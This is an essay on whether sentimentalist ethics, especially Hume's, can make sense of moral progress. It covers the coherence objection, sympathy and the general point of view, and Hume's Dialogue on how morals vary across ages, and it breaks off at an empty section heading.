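# Moral progress in a sentimentalist theory of human nature

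## The question and its terms

Moral sentimentalism is the view that moral distinctions, such as those between right and wrong or virtue and vice, depend on human feelings of approval and disapproval. Its modern history begins in early eighteenth-century Britain with the Earl of Shaftesbury and Francis Hutcheson, and David Hume and Adam Smith soon developed it further. People's feelings change, and so do the practices they approve of. A sentimentalist who considers changes of the past three centuries, such as the end of chattel slavery or votes for women, will want to say that people's values got better. But the theory may justify saying only that they changed. The difficulty is partly about what "better" could mean if moral distinctions depend on feelings, and partly about how much human nature allows those feelings to change, since that limits how much they can improve.

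### Sentimentalism and naturalism

The primatologist Frans de Waal tells a story about J., a handyman in a French seaside town, who spends a whole day fitting a skylight for a neighbour he barely knows. The work would normally cost more than six hundred euros, but J. asks for no payment. The neighbour and his wife eat lunch without offering him anything. A few days later the neighbour talks about how much fun it would be to take a scuba-diving course together, at about 150 euros. J. says he would love to go but can't afford it, and the neighbour goes alone. Antti Kauppinen, who repeats the story in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014), expects most readers to feel something against the neighbour and to think he acted wrongly. Sentimentalists hold that the feeling and the thought are closely connected, and that the feeling is more basic.

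"More basic" can mean several things. The feeling might explain why we think the neighbour acted wrongly, constitute that thought, or justify it. It might also help to make the thought true, and this last claim raises the trouble about progress most directly. Kauppinen's *Response-Dependence*, a supplement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out a formula that philosophers who make this claim often use. For wrongness, it is roughly this: necessarily, an action is wrong if and only if a subject S would respond to it with disapproval in circumstances C. What this amounts to depends on how one fills in S and C. S might be people as they are, people with full information and no bias, or people of good character. C usually requires at least that S sets personal interest aside, because my anger at a rival who beat me to a job is not yet a moral feeling. Here, a moral sentiment is a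 feeling of approval or disapproval towards a character, motive or action, felt by someone who considers it apart from personal interest.

Some views called sentimentalist do not fit this pattern. *Moral sentimentalism* (Gert, 2015) includes one on which feelings detect external properties, much as our sense of warmth detects heat, and we can then discover the nature of those properties. This view places the moral standard outside the feelings, so it avoids the difficulty about progress but has the realist's difficulties instead.

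Sentimentalism is traditionally opposed to moral rationalism, the view that people can know what is right by reason alone. Eighteenth-century rationalists often compared morality with mathematics, while sentimentalists compared it with beauty. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because sentimentalists also give reasoning a large role. Hume thought that people often had to reason a good deal, to establish the facts and draw the necessary distinctions, before they could judge by feeling.

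Moral realism is another opposing view, and it is harder to define. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), realists agree that moral claims purport to report facts and that at least some of those claims are true. A sentimentalist who accepts the formula above can agree with that much. Hume compared vice and virtue to colours and sounds, and few people think that colour's dependence on our eyes means nothing is red. The sentimentalist who accepts the formula denies the further claim, made by many realists, that moral facts hold independently of what anyone thinks or feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* calls the modest claim "minimal" realism and the stronger one "robust" realism. Other sentimentalists, the expressivists, reject even the minimal claim as usually understood. They think that a moral judgement expresses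 an attitude and does not report a fact about attitudes, and they need a different explanation of the word "better".

Much of the appeal of sentimentalism comes from naturalism, which has a narrow and a broad sense in ethics. The broad sense is the one that matters for progress. In the narrow sense, which is the subject of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006), a moral naturalist believes that there are moral facts that do not depend on anyone's attitudes, and that these are natural facts of the kind we learn about through scientific methods. Most sentimentalists are not naturalists in that sense. In the broad sense, a naturalist is committed to explaining morality from facts about human beings and their world, without appealing to non-natural moral facts or divine command. Sentimentalists are typical naturalists in this sense. In an earlier version of that entry,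 James Lenman borrows Simon Blackburn's description of this ambition as asking for no more than "a natural world, and patterns of reaction to it". Kauppinen (2012), in *Sentimentalism*, likewise sees no need for a moral reality beyond nature or for a moral law that binds every rational creature.

A naturalist in this sense must explain what makes a later morality better in terms of people, their feelings and their circumstances. This rules out the explanation that humanity is drawing closer to moral truths that lie outside nature. It also rules out appeals to providence or to a purpose in history, such as Hegel's view that world history gradually realises freedom by a logic of its own.

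### What might improve

Moral progress is moral change that is also improvement. A historian can establish that a practice declined, but to call the decline progress is to evaluate it, and an evaluation needs a standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* recounts that few philosophers now defend the idea that humanity as a whole is bound to advance, and that many settle for the view that progress is possible, local and reversible. Even calling a single change in a single society progress requires a standard, so the puzzle for sentimentalism remains.

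Philosophers also disagree about which improvements count. *Moral progress* (Sauer, Blunden and colleagues, 2021) contrasts a broad conception, which includes any morally desirable change, with narrow ones. On Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell's narrow conception, a change counts only if people brought it about by exercising or improving their moral capacities. If a tyrant dies of cancer, for example, his subjects are better off, but on this conception nobody has made moral progress. For this report, the underlying question of what gets better matters more. There are at least five candidates, and one can improve while another does not.

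Conduct can improve without any other moral change, as when people more often follow rules they already accepted. Violence and murder have declined sharply in Europe since about 1450. Buchanan and Powell attribute this largely to states becoming better at keeping the peace, rather than to any weakening of people's motives for killing each other.

Another candidate is institutions and rules, such as laws, courts, punishments and the unwritten norms of a trade or a village. A legislature can extend the vote or end a brutal penalty, sometimes before the public is convinced. Sauer and colleagues report from the literature that in many cases people adopt the progressive belief only after the change is under way.

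Moral beliefs can also improve. Many people used to think it wrong to lend money at interest or to marry across racial lines, and they treated sexism at work as morally neutral. Sometimes people need a new concept before their beliefs can change. Until they had the concept of sexual harassment, those who suffered it found it much harder to understand the injustice and explain it to others. Beliefs can also change before conduct does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of factory farming, which many people in Western societies find hard to justify but most continue to pay for.

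The sentiments themselves are a fourth candidate, and are easy to confuse with beliefs. Someone may sincerely believe that strangers' suffering matters as much as her neighbours' and still feel almost nothing when she hears of it. If the same news makes her indignant years later, her sentiments have changed without any change in her belief.

The last of the five is the standard by which we call any of the other four better or worse. Proposals for it range from a single quantity, such as total happiness, to Martha Nussbaum's list of ten central capabilities that a government should secure for its citizens. To a robust realist, it makes little sense to say that the standard itself improves, because the standard is fixed and only our grasp of it gets better or worse. A sentimentalist cannot separate the standard from our grasp of it so neatly. If the standard comes from the sentiments, a change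 in the sentiments seems to change the standard too, and it becomes unclear what would count as the sentiments changing *for the better*.

### The coherence objection

The plainest idea of progress is that a later state of affairs is better than an earlier one. The philosopher Dale Jamieson calls this the "naïve conception", and it works well enough as long as one fixed principle, or one stable set of virtues, applies to both states. The coherence objection turns on the suspicion that sentimentalism cannot supply anything of the kind. In numbered steps:

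1. People's moral sentiments set the moral standard, and nothing independent of those sentiments does.
2. Values improve only if the later values are better than the earlier ones by a standard that can compare the two, and not merely in their own eyes.
3. Between one age and another, people's moral sentiments either stay the same or change.
4. If they stay the same, so does the standard, and the values that rest on it have nothing to improve.
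5. If they change, the standard changes with them. Each age's values then pass by that age's own standard, and no other standard is left by which to compare the ages.
6. Therefore values never improve. They persist, or they change.

Step 1 is sentimentalism in its naturalist form. Step 3 looks like a truism, but it assumes that the sentiments of an age persist or change all together. Step 5 assumes that the standard changes as people's feelings change, rather than staying tied to the feelings of a particular time. The conclusion is more limited than it may appear. It leaves room for better information about the world and for progress in conduct, since people can meet a given standard more or less well even if it later changes. It rules out any improvement in the sentiments, in the standard that comes from them, or in moral beliefs that simply express them.

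A society may accept slavery in one century and condemn it in a later one. At first people buy and sell human beings, the courts enforce the sales, and respectable citizens feel nothing against the institution even when they consider it calmly and set aside their own profits. Their descendants regard it with horror and say that their society has improved, and by their standard it has. But the ancestors, if they could look ahead, would judge by their own standard, and might see lawful property confiscated and a natural order overturned. What makes the later view better, other than the fact that we happen to share it?

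The case also works in reverse, which many people find more disturbing. Kauppinen considers a simple theory on which an action is wrong for a person if and only if that person would disapprove of it on learning of it. On this theory, if we gradually came to approve of slavery, slavery would become right. Kauppinen, following a remark C. D. Broad made in the 1940s, answers that surely we would have become worse people. He calls this the Missing Rigidity Problem. He also describes a Missing Fallibility Problem. If my approval settles what is right, I can be mistaken about what is right only by being mistaken about what I approve of, so the cure for moral error would be better introspection. By the same reasoning, people in a society that approved of slavery made no moral mistake unless they misread their own feelings.

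The enslaved surely did not accept slavery, so one could fairly complain that such examples usually go wrong in saying "the society" did. The complaint shows that the formula does not specify whose feelings count as those of S, but it does not remove the difficulty by itself. The slaveholders gave the feelings of the enslaved little or no weight. Saying that they ought to have given them more already applies a standard, and the objector will ask whose feelings that standard comes from.

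People draw opposite lessons from the argument. A robust realist can treat it as a reason to abandon sentimentalism, because the abolition of slavery plainly was progress and so the standard must lie somewhere other than in our feelings. Some cultural relativists, who think that right and wrong make sense only within a particular culture, accept the conclusion and give up talk of moral progress. That is a serious loss. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, without a standard that applies both before and after the change, nobody can call even the abolition of chattel slavery an improvement, or steer a society away from an injustice it currently tolerates.

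### In principle and in practice

The coherence objection is about whether moral progress is possible in principle. If it holds, it holds even for creatures whose feelings are easily changed. Whether human beings can in fact change their feelings for the better is a separate question, though discussions of progress often conflate the two. Park (2024), in *Authority, Objectivity, and Progress in Naturalistic Ethics*, separates them, asking first whether there can be genuine progress rather than "mere change", and then whether such progress is within our power. Park argues that the answer to both is yes, within a naturalism that draws heavily on Hume and Smith.

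Answering no to either the question of principle or the practical question would leave the other open. It might make sense to say that a wider sympathy would be better than a narrow one even if human beings were incapable of it. Some writers argue for something close to this. They claim that evolution left us with a moral psychology that suits cooperation within small groups and excludes outsiders, so that any lasting extension of moral concern goes against our natural tendencies. Equally, history and psychology might show that moral feelings are very easy to reshape without showing that any of the changes was an improvement. Evidence about how people change therefore bears on the practical question, but the question of principle needs an argument about what "better" means.

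Human nature bears on both questions. In the practical question, a fixed nature is an obstacle because it limits how far feelings can change. In the question of principle, it might provide the constant measure that is missing according to the objection, but by step 4, if human nature were too constant, nothing in the sentiments could improve.

The answers bear on any proposal to fix values for the long term. If values can change but never improve, a generation that made its own values permanent would not deprive its successors of better values, though it might deprive them of other things. If values can improve, making them permanent might preserve that generation's moral mistakes for a very long time. This is the central fear about value lock-in, a state in which one set of values becomes so entrenched that it resists revision.

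## Hume's account of moral feeling and its correction

David Hume set out his moral theory twice. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), it was part of a "science of man" that he hoped to build on experience and observation. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he started from judgements of character that people generally share and looked for what those judgements have in common. Millican points out in *Hume* that Hume thought the *Enquiry* his best work and wanted readers to treat it, not the *Treatise*, as his settled view. In both books, Hume describes people correcting their first reactions to one another's characters. If people can correct mistaken reactions, sentimentalism has room for at least some kinds of improvement, though how much depends on what exactly they are correcting.

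### What reason can and cannot do

Hume's opponents were rationalists such as Samuel Clarke, who argued that it is as irrational to deny the wrongness of killing an innocent person as to deny that three times three is nine. The *Treatise*'s main reply, in the outline given by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume*, is short:

1. Moral distinctions can influence what people do.
2. Reason alone cannot influence what people do.
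3. Therefore moral distinctions do not come from reason alone.

The first premise is modest. People who believe that killing the innocent is wrong are less likely to do it. To defend the second, Hume divides reasoning into two kinds and argues that neither motivates action on its own. A merchant can calculate what she owes, but the sum matters to her only because she wants to pay her debts. Someone can learn from experience that a fruit is healthy, but this won't lead him to eat it unless he wants to be healthy.

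Hume adds a separate argument, that a passion does not represent anything. My anger may be a response to a friend's betrayal, but it is not a picture of the betrayal that could be accurate or inaccurate. So a passion cannot be true or false, and Hume concludes that it cannot conflict with reason either. He makes his notorious remark in this context, that a man could prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger without going against reason. He thought that we condemn this preference because of what we feel about it, and that the person who has it need not have made any error in reasoning.

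These arguments are weaker than their fame suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, Hume seems to say elsewhere in the *Treatise* that beliefs about coming pleasure or pain produce motives, which makes it hard to say what the second premise means. The step to the conclusion is also doubtful, because it seems to assume that if something cannot produce an effect by itself, it cannot by itself produce another thing that can. But a recruiter who cannot dismiss anyone may still appoint a manager who can.

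In the *Enquiry* Hume drops the argument about representation and relies on a simpler one, which Millican quotes at length. We need reason to find out which traits and actions are useful, but usefulness is only a tendency towards some end, and we would not care about the means if we did not care about the end. To prefer what is useful to society, a person must already have some feeling for other people's happiness and misery. This argument is enough for Hume's sentimentalism, and it doesn't require him to show that beliefs never move us.

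Hume's account also gives reason a large role. He compares moral judgement with judgement in the fine arts, where argument can correct "a false relish". In each of his examples, people's moral judgement of something changes when their beliefs about its effects change. People naturally praise giving money to beggars, until they notice (as Hume believed) that it encourages idleness. The ancients admired the assassins of tyrants, but later experience showed that assassination makes rulers more suspicious and cruel. Moralists long condemned luxury as a cause of faction, civil war and the loss of liberty. Then other writers argued that it encourages industry and the arts, and those they persuaded stopped regarding it as a vice.

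In each case people care about the welfare of society throughout, but they change their minds about what harms it, and their approval changes accordingly. Approval is therefore only as reliable as the beliefs behind it. If Hume was wrong about the effects of giving to beggars, for example, his reasoning led him to withdraw approval from something that deserved it.

### How sympathy works

Hume still has to explain why anyone cares about the happiness of people they have never met. His answer in the *Treatise* is sympathy, which here means a process by which one person comes to feel what another feels, rather than pity or kindness. He describes how it works in *Of the love of fame*.

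When a woman sees a man wince, she cannot observe his pain directly, but infers it from his face, voice and movements. At first she has only an idea of his pain, as she might of any other fact about him. But in Hume's theory of mind, an idea of a feeling differs from the feeling itself only in force and liveliness, so an idea that becomes lively enough turns into the feeling. The extra liveliness comes from her awareness of herself, which is always present and at least as vivid as anything else in her mind. Some of that vividness passes to whatever she connects with herself. Because the man is a human being like her and is standing close by, her idea of his pain gains strength until she feels pain too.

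The process can also begin with the causes of a feeling. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, Hume imagines watching assistants lay out bandages and heat irons for a surgical operation. The sight would fill him with pity and terror before the surgeon had touched the patient.

Sympathy depends on connections with oneself, so it is uneven from the start. All human beings resemble one another to some extent, which is why we can sympathise with anyone at all. But we sympathise more readily with people who share our manners, character, country or language, and with relatives and acquaintances. Hume writes that other people's sentiments "have little influence, when far remov'd from us". The resemblance and nearness that turn a thought about someone's pain into pain of our own also make us feel a neighbour's pain more than a foreigner's, so we could not remove the bias and leave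 sympathy as it is.

Sympathy passes on hostile feelings as well as gentle ones. Hume lists hatred and resentment, along with courage and mirth, among the passions he catches from others, and he thinks sympathy explains why people of one nation have similar temperaments. Someone who grows up among slaveholders will catch their contempt for the people they enslave at least as easily as those people's suffering.

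Moral approval arises when we sympathise with those whom a character trait affects. A generous person tends to make others happy. When we consider this trait, we share in their happiness, and this pleasure is our approval. A cruel person tends to make others miserable, and our share in their misery is our disapproval. Hume holds that we approve of traits that are useful or agreeable, either to the person who has them or to others, and that we judge actions only as signs of such traits. Sympathy can be strong enough to produce approval or disapproval but too weak to make us act. A badly planned house may displease me because I think of the inconvenience to its owner, yet I may refuse to give a shilling towards rebuilding it.

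Hume leaves this mechanism out of the *Enquiry*, where he treats fellow-feeling, or "humanity", as a principle we can plainly observe in human nature. In a passage that Millican quotes, he still says that sympathy is much fainter than our concern for ourselves, and that sympathy with remote people is much fainter than sympathy with those near us.

### The general point of view

Hume raises an objection to his own view that moral approval comes from sympathy. An Englishman sympathises more with his countrymen than with people in China, but he approves equally of the same qualities in both places. If approval came from sympathy, it should be stronger for the English. Hume makes a similar comparison between a diligent servant and Marcus Brutus, whom he treats as a great Roman patriot. An employer may feel more affection for the servant, but does not conclude that the servant has the better character.

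Hume replies that when we judge someone's character, we set aside our own interests and consider him from the position of those who have dealings with him. If we each judged from our own position, we would constantly contradict one another and ourselves, because our position changes and a stranger can soon become a friend. To have any reasonable conversation about character, we "fix on some *steady* and *general* points of view." We correct for distance in a similar way when we judge beauty. A beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces than close up, but we don't say that it has become less beautiful, because we know how it would look if we came nearer.

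We also correct for luck. Hume writes that "Virtue in rags is still virtue". A generous man in a dungeon can do nobody any good, and we may feel less warmly towards him than towards a rich benefactor, but we do not call him less virtuous.

Invented numbers make the correction easier to follow. A man beats his servant, causing 10 units of pain. A neighbour who sees the servant every day sympathises with him at a weight of 0.8 and feels 0.8 × 10 = 8 units of disapproval. A foreigner who reads about the beating sympathises at a weight of 0.1 and feels 1 unit. If they report only their feelings, the neighbour calls the man a monster and the foreigner calls him a little harsh. They seem to disagree about his character, though they differ only in their distance from the servant.

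Now both of them take up the position of those close to the servant, who is one of the people the man deals with. The weight is then 0.8 for each of them, so both arrive at 8 and the gap of 7 units disappears. The foreigner may come to feel the stronger disapproval, or he may still feel 1 but judge that the cruelty merits 8, because he knows how he would feel if he were closer. Hume allows for both, writing that experience teaches us to correct our sentiments, "or at least" to correct our language when the sentiments are too stubborn.

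Hume says people seldom love what is far away and brings them no benefit, and rarely forgive someone who opposes their interests, however justified the opposition. In such cases we say that reason requires us to be impartial but that we can't bring ourselves to be. Hume thinks this "reason" is a calm passion, which we mistake for reason because it disturbs the mind so little. The corrected judgement may therefore do little to change what people do.

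A more serious limit is that agreement removes the differences between people's points of view but does not correct a bias they share. Suppose the neighbour and the foreigner both come from societies in which servants do not count. When they consider the man from a common position, they think of his family, his guests and his trading partners, but not of the servant. The servant's pain now has a weight of 0 for both, so they agree completely that the beating is no blemish on the man's character. Their agreed judgement is more mistaken than the foreigner's first, feeble reaction was.

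People who leave the servant out have made a mistake by Hume's own description, since he says that we consider everyone whom a person's qualities affect, whether they are "our acquaintance or strangers, countrymen or foreigners". But his explanation of why people adopt the general point of view gives them little reason to notice the omission. They adopt it to avoid contradictions in conversation, and a servant who has no part in the conversation cannot contradict anyone. The social pressure that keeps people to the standard may therefore not make them include him.

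It is also unclear whose perspectives the standard includes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, at least for natural virtues such as kindness, the general point of view consists of the perspectives of people who interact directly with the person we are judging. A slaveholder interacts directly with the people he enslaves, so their suffering counts against him, but an investor in a slaving voyage may never meet the captives, so their suffering may not count against him. Hume could appeal to justice, which he says we approve of because it benefits a whole society, but that raises the question of whom the society includes.

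### Correction or automatic agreement

Hume's interpreters disagree about what happens when someone takes the general point of view. Most think that our moral feelings vary with our sympathies and that we correct or overrule these feelings by imagining ourselves in a better position. Chamberlain calls this interpretation the Correction Thesis and rejects it in *Hume on Calm Passions, Moral Sentiments, and the "Common Point of View"*. Defenders of the thesis include Geoffrey Sayre-McCord and Don Garrett, who see a close analogy between Hume's moral standard and the standard by which a competent critic judges art. The comparison fits the *Enquiry*'s remarks on false relish. A good critic can be right about a book that most readers dislike, and other readers can learn to judge as the critic does.

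Defenders of correction must also explain why judgements from the general point of view have authority over our other reactions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several answers. For Sayre-McCord, the general point of view lets us avoid the practical conflicts that arise when everyone judges from a private position. Jacqueline Taylor holds that its authority comes from a process of social deliberation that calls for good judgement. Rachel Cohon holds that it has authority because it is the position from which we are most likely to form true moral beliefs. For Kate Abramson, it lets us tell whether a trait helps someone to act properly within his relationships and social roles.

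The choice matters to the servant because a standpoint meant only to avoid conflict may succeed while ignoring him, as long as he is powerless. Abramson's answer has a different difficulty, since sometimes we need to judge the role itself, such as that of a slave's master. On Cohon's answer, people care about getting the judgement right and not only about agreeing, so they have a better reason to look for those they have left out.

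Chamberlain thinks that, at least according to the *Enquiry*, we do not correct our moral feelings, because they already agree. On this reading, custom has taught us to associate kinds of character trait with happiness or misery. Once we class someone's behaviour as cruel, the thought of the misery that cruelty usually brings comes to mind by itself, and disapproval follows without reflection. Hume's example of such a habit is a man hanging at a great height in an iron cage, who is afraid even though he knows the iron will hold him, because he cannot help associating height with falling. In the same way, we approve of the generous man in the dungeon even though we know he can help nobody.

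Chamberlain combines this with Hume's distinction between violent and calm passions. Thinking about a particular object in detail can stir up violent passions, while thinking of it only as an instance of a kind produces a calm passion that we hardly notice. Hume illustrates this with a vote in ancient Athens. The citizens learned that a secret proposal would benefit them greatly but was unjust, and they rejected it. Hume thinks the benefit did not tempt them much because they knew of it only in general terms. According to Chamberlain, moral disapproval is calm and does not weaken with distance because it responds to cruelty as a kind.

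On this reading, the figures of 8 and 1 in the example measure the neighbour's and the foreigner's distress or anger, not their moral disapproval. Both already feel the same calm disapproval of cruelty alongside these stronger feelings, and taking up the general point of view is simply expressing that disapproval without the stronger feelings. In support, Chamberlain cites Hume's observation that a man who calls someone his enemy or rival speaks for himself, but expects his audience to share his sentiment if he calls the same person vicious or depraved.

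The *Treatise* fits the correction reading better, since Hume says there that the sentiments from which approval arises "must vary according to the distance or contiguity of the objects". Chamberlain grants that several passages in the *Treatise* seem to support correction, and leaves open what Hume intended there. The *Enquiry* is less clear. Chamberlain has to treat two of its remarks as misleading, one that "judgment" corrects our uneven emotions and another that we correct for feelings of "love and approbation". In his favour, most people seem to disapprove of cruelty in a distant country without first having to exercise their imagination. His account is less convincing where people have learned to overlook a whole class of victims, because it is doubtful that the right response arises by itself in such cases.

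### Which improvements each reading allows

On both readings, moral feelings can improve through better knowledge. Suppose the neighbour and the foreigner do consider the servant, but believe that servants hardly feel a beating and put his pain at 2 units. They will agree on a disapproval of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. If they discover that the pain is really 10, their disapproval should rise to 8. On the correction reading, they now sympathise with the pain he actually feels. On Chamberlain's reading, they learn to connect such beatings with more misery than before.

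On the correction reading, moral progress can also come from a better perspective. People can notice that self-interest or distance has distorted their reactions, or that they have left out someone the conduct affects. This gives Hume an answer to the Missing Fallibility Problem. Members of a slaveholding society might read their own feelings with perfect accuracy and still be wrong, because they have not considered slavery from the position of the enslaved. When they do, their sentiments may improve along with their judgements. If their sentiments do not change, only what they believe and say will improve.

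Chamberlain sees narrower scope for correcting moral feeling, because the response is automatic and reasoning can only influence it beforehand. Experience can teach people what effects a kind of trait has. Hume thought that "uncultivated nations" admired courage more than justice because they had not yet fully experienced the advantages of justice. People can also reclassify what they see. In Chamberlain's example, we approve of a colleague who never spends money on social activities because he seems prudent. When someone points out that he takes little interest in other people anyway, we begin to think of him as selfish and disapprove. But reclassification can also make judgements worse. People who learn to think of a slave's escape as theft will disapprove of it just as automatically.

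Hume also tries to change minds by pointing to a pattern in what people already admire. According to Millican, Hume first argues that the accepted virtues are all useful or agreeable to someone, then argues that celibacy, fasting and the other "monkish virtues" are neither. He invites readers to count these as vices instead. Millican cautions that people may agree on the words and still disagree on the substance. Everyone counts courage as a virtue and rashness as a vice, but that does not settle where one ends and the other begins, or whether usefulness should decide it.

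These corrections weaken step 5 of the coherence objection, the claim that when sentiments change, the standard changes with them. The people who stopped condemning luxury could defend their change of sentiment by appealing to the welfare of society, which the earlier moralists also cared about. If they were right about luxury's effects, the earlier moralists were mistaken by their own standard. Someone who starts to take the servant's pain into account can make a similar argument to those who ignored it, provided that those people accept that everyone affected should count.

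The defence fails with a person who knows all the facts, considers everyone affected, and still feels nothing about their happiness or misery. Hume has no argument that would make such a person care. He relies instead on a feeling that, as he puts it in the *Enquiry*, "nature has made universal in the whole species".

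## Hume on what is fixed in human nature and what changes

Hume needs this concern for human happiness to be constant over time as well as universal. If it came and went over the centuries, nobody could appeal to it to show that an earlier age had made a moral mistake. But Hume, who wrote a six-volume history of England, knew how much manners and moral opinions had varied. So he has to explain how one human nature could lead people to admire such different things.

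### What Hume takes to be fixed

Hume's best-known statement on the subject comes from his discussion of free will in "Of Liberty and Necessity", a section of *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He argues that actions follow from motives as regularly as natural events follow from their causes. In his view, ambition, avarice, self-love, vanity, friendship, generosity and public spirit have motivated everything people have done since the world began, so anyone who wants to understand the Greeks and Romans can study the French and the English. If a traveller described a nation whose people had no avarice, ambition or revenge and knew only friendship, generosity and public spirit, Hume says, we would know he was lying as surely as if he had reported centaurs.

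By the same reasoning, we should not believe anyone who predicts such a nation. That rules out some hopes for moral progress, but fewer than it might seem. Hume says these passions are "mixed in various degrees" and spread through society. He treats the list of passions and the way each works as fixed, but not how much avarice or public spirit a society contains. A few paragraphs later he adds that people in the same circumstances do not all act alike, and that custom and education "mould the human mind from its infancy". Two nations could share all seven passions and still raise their children so differently that one became much more generous than the other.

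Hume sounds stricter in *Of the origin of government*, a section of the *Treatise*, where he writes that it is "impossible to change or correct any thing material in our nature" and that the most we can do is change our circumstances. The particular weakness he has in mind is that a nearby good moves us more than a distant one, even when we know the distant one is greater. When people decide what to do in a year's time, they choose the greater good because both options are far away. As the day approaches, the smaller good comes within reach and they abandon the plan. Hume thinks reflection, advice from friends and repeated resolutions do little to help.

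Hume's remedy doesn't try to cure people of preferring immediate gains to distant ones, but gives some of them an immediate interest in justice. Most people have a distant interest in upholding justice and are often tempted by some immediate gain from breaking it. Magistrates have an immediate interest in keeping order, because they have no stake in most disputes and are content with their position. They can also compel everyone else to keep order, and organise work that private people cannot. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest. Hume observes that governments build bridges and open harbours, although the people who run them have the same weaknesses as everyone else.

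Conduct can therefore improve a great deal without any change in human nature. But the arrangement depends on magistrates having no personal stake in the matters they judge. A magistrate who owns slaves has an immediate interest in one kind of injustice, and his office gives him the power to enforce it.

Unlike these two passages, *A Dialogue*, a short piece Hume published with his second *Enquiry* in 1751, is directly about what people approve of. Hume claims there that all the changes in religion, language, laws and customs since the fall of Greece and Rome have produced no "considerable innovation in the primary sentiments of morals", meaning people's basic dispositions to approve and disapprove. He compares these sentiments with our sense of beauty. Horace praised low foreheads and Anacreon praised eyebrows that meet, but the ancient statues of Apollo and Venus are still our models. Hume's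 claim about the primary sentiments matters most for the coherence objection because, if it is true, people in different ages would have a common standard. He makes the claim near the end of the conversation, which begins with the best evidence he can find against it.

### Fourli and France

In the conversation, the unnamed narrator's well-travelled friend Palamedes describes a civilised country called Fourli, where everyone admires a man named Alcheic. With the town's approval, Alcheic courts a young male student. He has married his sister and killed his own child. His most celebrated deed was joining twenty or thirty others in stabbing Usbek, a close friend who had once saved his life and had made him an heir. When a partner in a project beat him, he took it patiently, and when his health failed he hanged himself, which was widely applauded.

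The narrator does not believe this and says such manners are hardly compatible with human nature. Palamedes then reveals he has been describing Athens, with some details from Rome. Usbek is Julius Caesar, and the ancients put up statues to his killers. The patient man is the Athenian general Themistocles, who told an angry Spartan commander to strike him, but to hear him first.

In reply, the narrator describes the French as they might appear to an Athenian. They boast of seducing their friends' wives, take pride in serving a king who may ruin or imprison them, and fight to the death over a joke. They shut some of their children away so that another child can inherit everything, which a commentary from Pomona College takes as a reference to monasteries and convents. Palamedes is delighted, because the description supports his case. He argues that if the two most polished nations in history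 would despise each other's heroes, moral judgements must rest chiefly on "fashion, vogue, custom, and law".

The narrator answers by comparing morals to two rivers. The Rhine and the Rhone rise in the same mountain and are moved by the same gravity, but one flows north and the other south, only because the ground slopes differently. In morals, gravity corresponds to people's approval of useful or agreeable qualities, and the slope to their beliefs, circumstances and customs. The Pomona commentary takes the narrator to speak for Hume most of the time, which is reasonable, since the narrator's account of virtue here is Hume's own.

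The comparison is only as good as its explanation of particular cases, and the killing of tyrants suits Hume best. The narrator asks how the ancients could have recovered their liberty from a usurper too powerful for the law to reach. He says the only possible reply is to point out the great inconveniences of assassination, and that anyone who had clearly proved these to the ancients would have "reformed their sentiments". So Hume thinks the ancients admired Brutus because of a belief about the consequences of assassination, and would have stopped admiring him if they had given up that belief. If he is right, the case is like that of luxury, and the ancients could have corrected their sentiments by a standard they already accepted. But he offers no evidence that they would have done so, and people often go on admiring a hero after losing their reasons for it.

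Duelling is a harder case. The narrator says that nothing can be more absurd and barbarous, but also notes that duellists pride themselves on courage, honour, fidelity and friendship, which people have always esteemed. Its defenders claim that it makes people polite. To show that they are mistaken by their own standard, a critic would have to prove either that it does not or that politeness is not worth the deaths. The first is a question of fact, but the second depends on how much politeness and life matter, and people who value both may weigh them differently.

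Hume admits as much about relations between men and women. The French have given up some domestic happiness for a freer and livelier society. The narrator says that both ends are good but hard to reconcile, and that nations sometimes lean too far one way and sometimes the other. He is similarly relaxed about marriage between half-siblings, which Athenian law allowed when they had the same father. He thinks reason can't determine exactly which relatives may marry, so law or custom has to draw the line.

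*Universal Moral Standards and the Problem of Cultural Relativism* (2013) sorts the moral disagreements Hume recognises into four kinds. In the first, one side is right and the other wrong. In the second, moral principles are too imprecise to settle the matter, so more than one view is reasonable. The third concerns morally indifferent matters of taste, and the fourth arises from what Hume calls "artificial" ways of life. The article defends Hume's conclusion that relativism is mistaken in every case. But a society that changes its view corrects a moral error only if its earlier view was wrong, not if it moves from one reasonable view to another.

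Moral sentiments can also change with circumstances without improving. People at war value military virtues more than people at peace do, and they have good reason to. Hume thinks that the same degree of luxury may ruin a Swiss but encourage industry in a Frenchman or an Englishman, so we shouldn't expect the same sentiments in Berne as in London. If Berne became a great trading city and its citizens began to approve of luxury, they would not have to conclude that their grandparents had been wrong. Much of moral history may be adaptation of this kind.

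Palamedes's last objection is that people admired both the Greek philosopher Diogenes and the French mathematician and religious writer Blaise Pascal, each in his own age, though the two lived very differently. Diogenes hardened himself against discomfort so that he would depend on nobody, and indulged his appetites in public. Pascal despised himself, sought out suffering for its own sake and tried to be indifferent to his closest relations. The narrator replies that an experiment which works in air may fail in a vacuum. Similarly, he says, people under the influence of religious superstition or philosophical enthusiasm live "in a different element", and nobody can predict what will please them.

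This reply weakens Hume's case. He has just said that people have only ever recommended a quality as a virtue because it was useful or agreeable, and he now sets aside some of the most obvious counterexamples. Palamedes has pointed out that modern religion governs people's whole conduct, including their thoughts. If most Europeans grew up under its influence, it is hard to treat that influence as an exceptional condition, like a vacuum. Hume could have said instead that Pascal's self-denial looked useful to people who expected an eternal reward for it. Their mistake would then be another false belief about consequences, like the ancients' belief about assassination, and Hume would not need to make an exception.

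Despite this weakness, the *Dialogue* gives Hume an answer to step 3 of the coherence objection, which treats an age's sentiments as a single thing that either persists or changes. If Hume is right, people's basic approvals persist while their judgements of particular practices change, and they can use those approvals to tell which changes were improvements. But this answer doesn't allow the basic approvals themselves to improve. They are also so general that a slaveholder and an abolitionist can both approve of qualities that are useful to others while disagreeing about which others count.

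### Justice and the progress of the sentiments

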